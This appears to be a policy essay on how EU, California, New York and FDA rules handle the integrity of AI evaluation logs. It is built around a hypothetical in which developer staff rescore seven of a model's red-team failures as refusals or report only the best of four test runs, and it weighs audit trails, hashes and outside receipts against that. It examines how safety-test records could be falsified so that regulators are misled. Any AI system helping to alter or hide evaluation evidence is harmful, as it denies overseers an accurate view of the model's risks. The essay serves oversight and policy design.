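None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, and the wording of the four articles didn't change. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

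The same amendment strengthened the European Union's AI Office, which supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It would supervise the hiring tool. The office can order a company to retain data and documents, copy its records, and seal them during an inspection. A retention order is useful once somebody is suspicious, but it can't recover a log that the developer has already deleted or reveal that an engineer rescored seven answers last spring.

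The AI Office could fine a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion up to €100 million for a misleading answer and up to €300 million for failing to keep the logs. It could presumably impose both fines, so lying about missing logs could increase the total.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

M itself is a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. The AI Act has separate rules for these models. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under them since August 2026. Many leading developers have signed a code of practice to show that they comply, but Meta refused.

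Under the code's chapter on safety, which covers the most capable models, developers keep a detailed description of their evaluations, the results and their safety measures for ten years after release, and give it to the AI Office on request. They also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessments. But a developer could write the description of an evaluation from a log that somebody had already altered.

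Under the chapter on transparency, developers should control the quality and integrity of their model documentation and protect it from "unintended alterations". That phrase fits accidentally overwriting a file better than deliberately changing seven failures to refusals, although "integrity" may cover both. The safety chapter, which deals with evaluation results, doesn't repeat this wording.

Another part of the code may be more useful against tampering. A developer's report to the AI Office normally has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If someone had rescored seven of M's 400 answers as refusals without changing their text, anyone who read one of those seven would notice that it wasn't a refusal. Five random samples have only an 8% chance of including one, but the AI Office can ask for more. The AI Office should choose the entry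 numbers itself, because a developer that chooses them can avoid those seven.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a model, these developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

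Neither law requires the developer to keep the tests behind that summary. If it redacts part of a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But leaving M's 400 transcripts out of a summary isn't redacting them, so both laws would apparently allow the developer to delete them the next day.

New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. The earlier text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), would have required developers to record the tests and results used in their assessments in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the testing procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. This would have been more useful for checking the "2 of 400" figure than anything in either state's law today. But a developer that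 ran the test four times could have argued that it had "used" only the best run.

The governor signed that version in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follows California's law closely and leaves out the duty to keep test records. It also lowers the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The state's new AI office can consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able to restore part of what lawmakers removed.

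Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The ban would therefore apply to "2 of 400" only if the prohibited help concerned something like building a biological weapon. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, so if an engineer secretly rescored seven failures and the company's leaders published the result in good faith, the company may not have broken this rule. The ban also covers developers with less than $500 million in revenue, but the penalties for breaking it don't apply to them.

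Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also gives $1 million as California's limit for each violation, which is a small cost for a company that earns billions. California's protection for whistleblowers may discourage tampering more than the fine does, because a colleague may be the only person who knows about the seven answers. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public.

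Federal criminal law can be much harsher. Cruise's $500,000 fine was for providing a false record to influence a federal investigation, and a person convicted of that crime can go to prison for up to 20 years. But prosecutors must show a connection to a federal matter, which a summary published to satisfy a state law might not have.

### Two unfinished logging standards

The AI Act leaves technical details to standards. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if a company follows one that the EU has officially listed for this purpose, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers.

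Two draft standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is international and covers logging in any AI system. The European prEN 18229-1 is written for the AI Act and also covers transparency and human oversight. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. Smith reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out to national standards bodies for comment.

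Standards use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "can" for a possibility, so small differences in wording matter. The November 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), handles integrity like this:

| Topic | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what integrity protection the logs need | "shall" | Required |
| Recording entries so that their integrity lasts | "should" | Recommended |
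| Giving each entry a timestamp | "should" | Recommended |
| Keeping entries in the order of events, where feasible | "should" | Recommended |
| Checking that nobody has tampered with the log | "can" | Optional |

The draft's general requirements don't name any method for protecting logs, such as hashes or signatures. Each organization works out how much protection its logs need, taking into account the laws that apply to it. A developer that sent a hash to its regulator every evening and one that decided a password was enough could both claim to follow the standard.

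Some of the draft's other requirements would help an investigator. The technical documentation has to explain how accurate any timestamps are and what the system does when it runs out of room for new entries, so an overseer could at least find out whether it drops them.

The draft's storage rules may make tampering harder to detect. According to VDE, the draft asks for secure backups of legally required logs, and for rules about who may read, write or delete them. Outsiders can have access only if they can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when they no longer need them. These limits make sense for private data, but an outside copy is often what exposes a missing or altered record, as in the Tesla case. An auditor who has to delete M's log should keep its hash.

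VDE's list of topics in prEN 18229-1 covers which events to log, what to tell the companies that use a system, and the special rules for biometric identification, but it doesn't include protection against alteration.

### Does the AI Act require cryptographic logs?

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require tamper-evident logs, although companies that sell logging software often claim that it does. It doesn't mention hashes, signatures or tampering. It requires a system to be able to record certain events, and the system can do that in an ordinary text file.

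The Act arguably requires some protection anyway. Article 12 is meant to make a system's behavior traceable, and nobody can reliably trace it through a log that any employee can rewrite. Article 17 requires developers to have procedures for keeping records. The EU's data protection law also requires companies to protect the integrity of personal data, and the hiring tool's logs would contain a lot of it. A court could well decide that a log open to everyone in the company doesn't meet these duties.

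But a developer with a duty to protect logs doesn't have to use cryptography. It could restrict who can edit the log, copy it to another company's servers or use write-once storage. Article 15, which vendors may also cite, requires high-risk systems to resist cyberattacks by outsiders who try to change how a system behaves. It doesn't prohibit developers from rewriting their own logs. And when lawmakers wanted something specific, they spelled it out, as they did for the signed test reports and the contents of biometric logs.

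So the vendors' claim misdescribes the text, although the product may still be a good way to comply. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 12 and 26, among others, and it could ask for more in them. Until then, a company thinking of buying a cryptographic log should ask who outside the company would hold the latest hash, because the log adds very little extra protection if nobody does.

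### Drug records under 21 CFR Part 11

The US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is much more explicit. Part 11 of its regulations applies when other FDA rules require a record and a company keeps it electronically. The company needs a secure, computer-generated audit trail that shows when someone created, changed or deleted a record. Part 11 also requires that "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it. For a batch of medicine, that generally means until a year after the expiry date.

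If Part 11 applied to M's evaluation log, an engineer could still correct a score, but the log would have to keep the old score readable and show when it was changed. The rule lets the company choose how to do this.

Part 11 suggests encryption and digital signatures only for open systems, where the people responsible for the records don't control who has access. A developer's own log would be a closed system, which needs access controls and an audit trail but no cryptography. This makes sense if the main threat comes from outside, but much less sense if the developer's management might want to change the log.

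FDA inspectors have found many of the problems that could affect an AI evaluation. In 2005, they compared electronic test data with paper records at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, and discovered failing results that the company hadn't reported. Able recalled all its products and went bankrupt. In a 2015 warning letter to the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Hisun, the FDA described analysts who repeated tests without justification, deleted data and used administrator passwords to manipulate the testing system.

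The Indian company Ranbaxy admitted giving the FDA false dates for tests of how well its drugs kept over time. It ran some tests weeks or months later than it reported, and ran others within days of each other instead of months apart. Its American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, and the company paid $500 million in total to settle criminal and civil cases that also covered badly made drugs. A former executive had reported the company to the authorities.

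The FDA calls repeating a test until it passes "testing into compliance". Its 2018 guidance says that this breaks drug manufacturing rules and that companies must keep and consider all their test data, including data from failed runs. The AI laws have no equally clear rule about a developer that runs a red-team test four times and submits the best result.

These cases show that an explicit rule doesn't stop people from falsifying records, especially if the testers also have administrator rights. But the rules gave inspectors a right to see the original data and something definite to look for. An inspector who finds that an audit trail is missing can act on that without first proving that someone changed a result.

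### Should the law prescribe a method?

One reason to prescribe a method is that vague rules let the developer decide how much protection is appropriate, even if it is the party most likely to cheat. Another is that a regulator that becomes suspicious in June can't go back and collect the hashes that the developer should have sent in March. A common method would also let one regulator check every developer's logs with the same software. Cost is a weak objection to prescribing a method for a log as short as M's.

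The best reason to leave the method open is that cryptographic methods become less secure over time. SHA-1 was a respectable hash function when Part 11 came out in 1997, but it is now too weak for a new system. If the EU had required a popular kind of elliptic-curve signature in 2024, developers might now be legally required to use a signature that a large quantum computer could break. Even a quick change to a law takes months. Lawmakers introduced New York's amendment in January 2026, and the governor signed it in late March.

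Detailed rules can also cost more than they are worth. In 2003, after companies complained about the expense, the FDA announced that it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and generally not enforce some of its requirements, including some of those on audit trails. The underlying rules for drug records still applied. Companies may also do only what a rule lists. For example, a developer could keep an intact hash chain for its one good run without disclosing three other runs.

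Politicians have so far chosen to leave developers a lot of freedom. A California State Assembly committee said SB 53 takes "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and the US government's advice on signing and tracking training data is voluntary.

Part 11 suggests a reasonable compromise in which the law sets the required result and a standard that experts can update sets the method. For M, the law could require that every correction leave the old entry readable, that someone outside the company receive proof of the log's contents every day, and that the developer register each official test run before it starts. None of these requirements depends on a particular hash or signature. The standard could list the hashes and signatures that are currently safe, and could refer to existing designs such as SCITT for the receipts. ISO/IEC 24970 could meet part of this need if a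 later version changed the tamper check from "can" to "shall".
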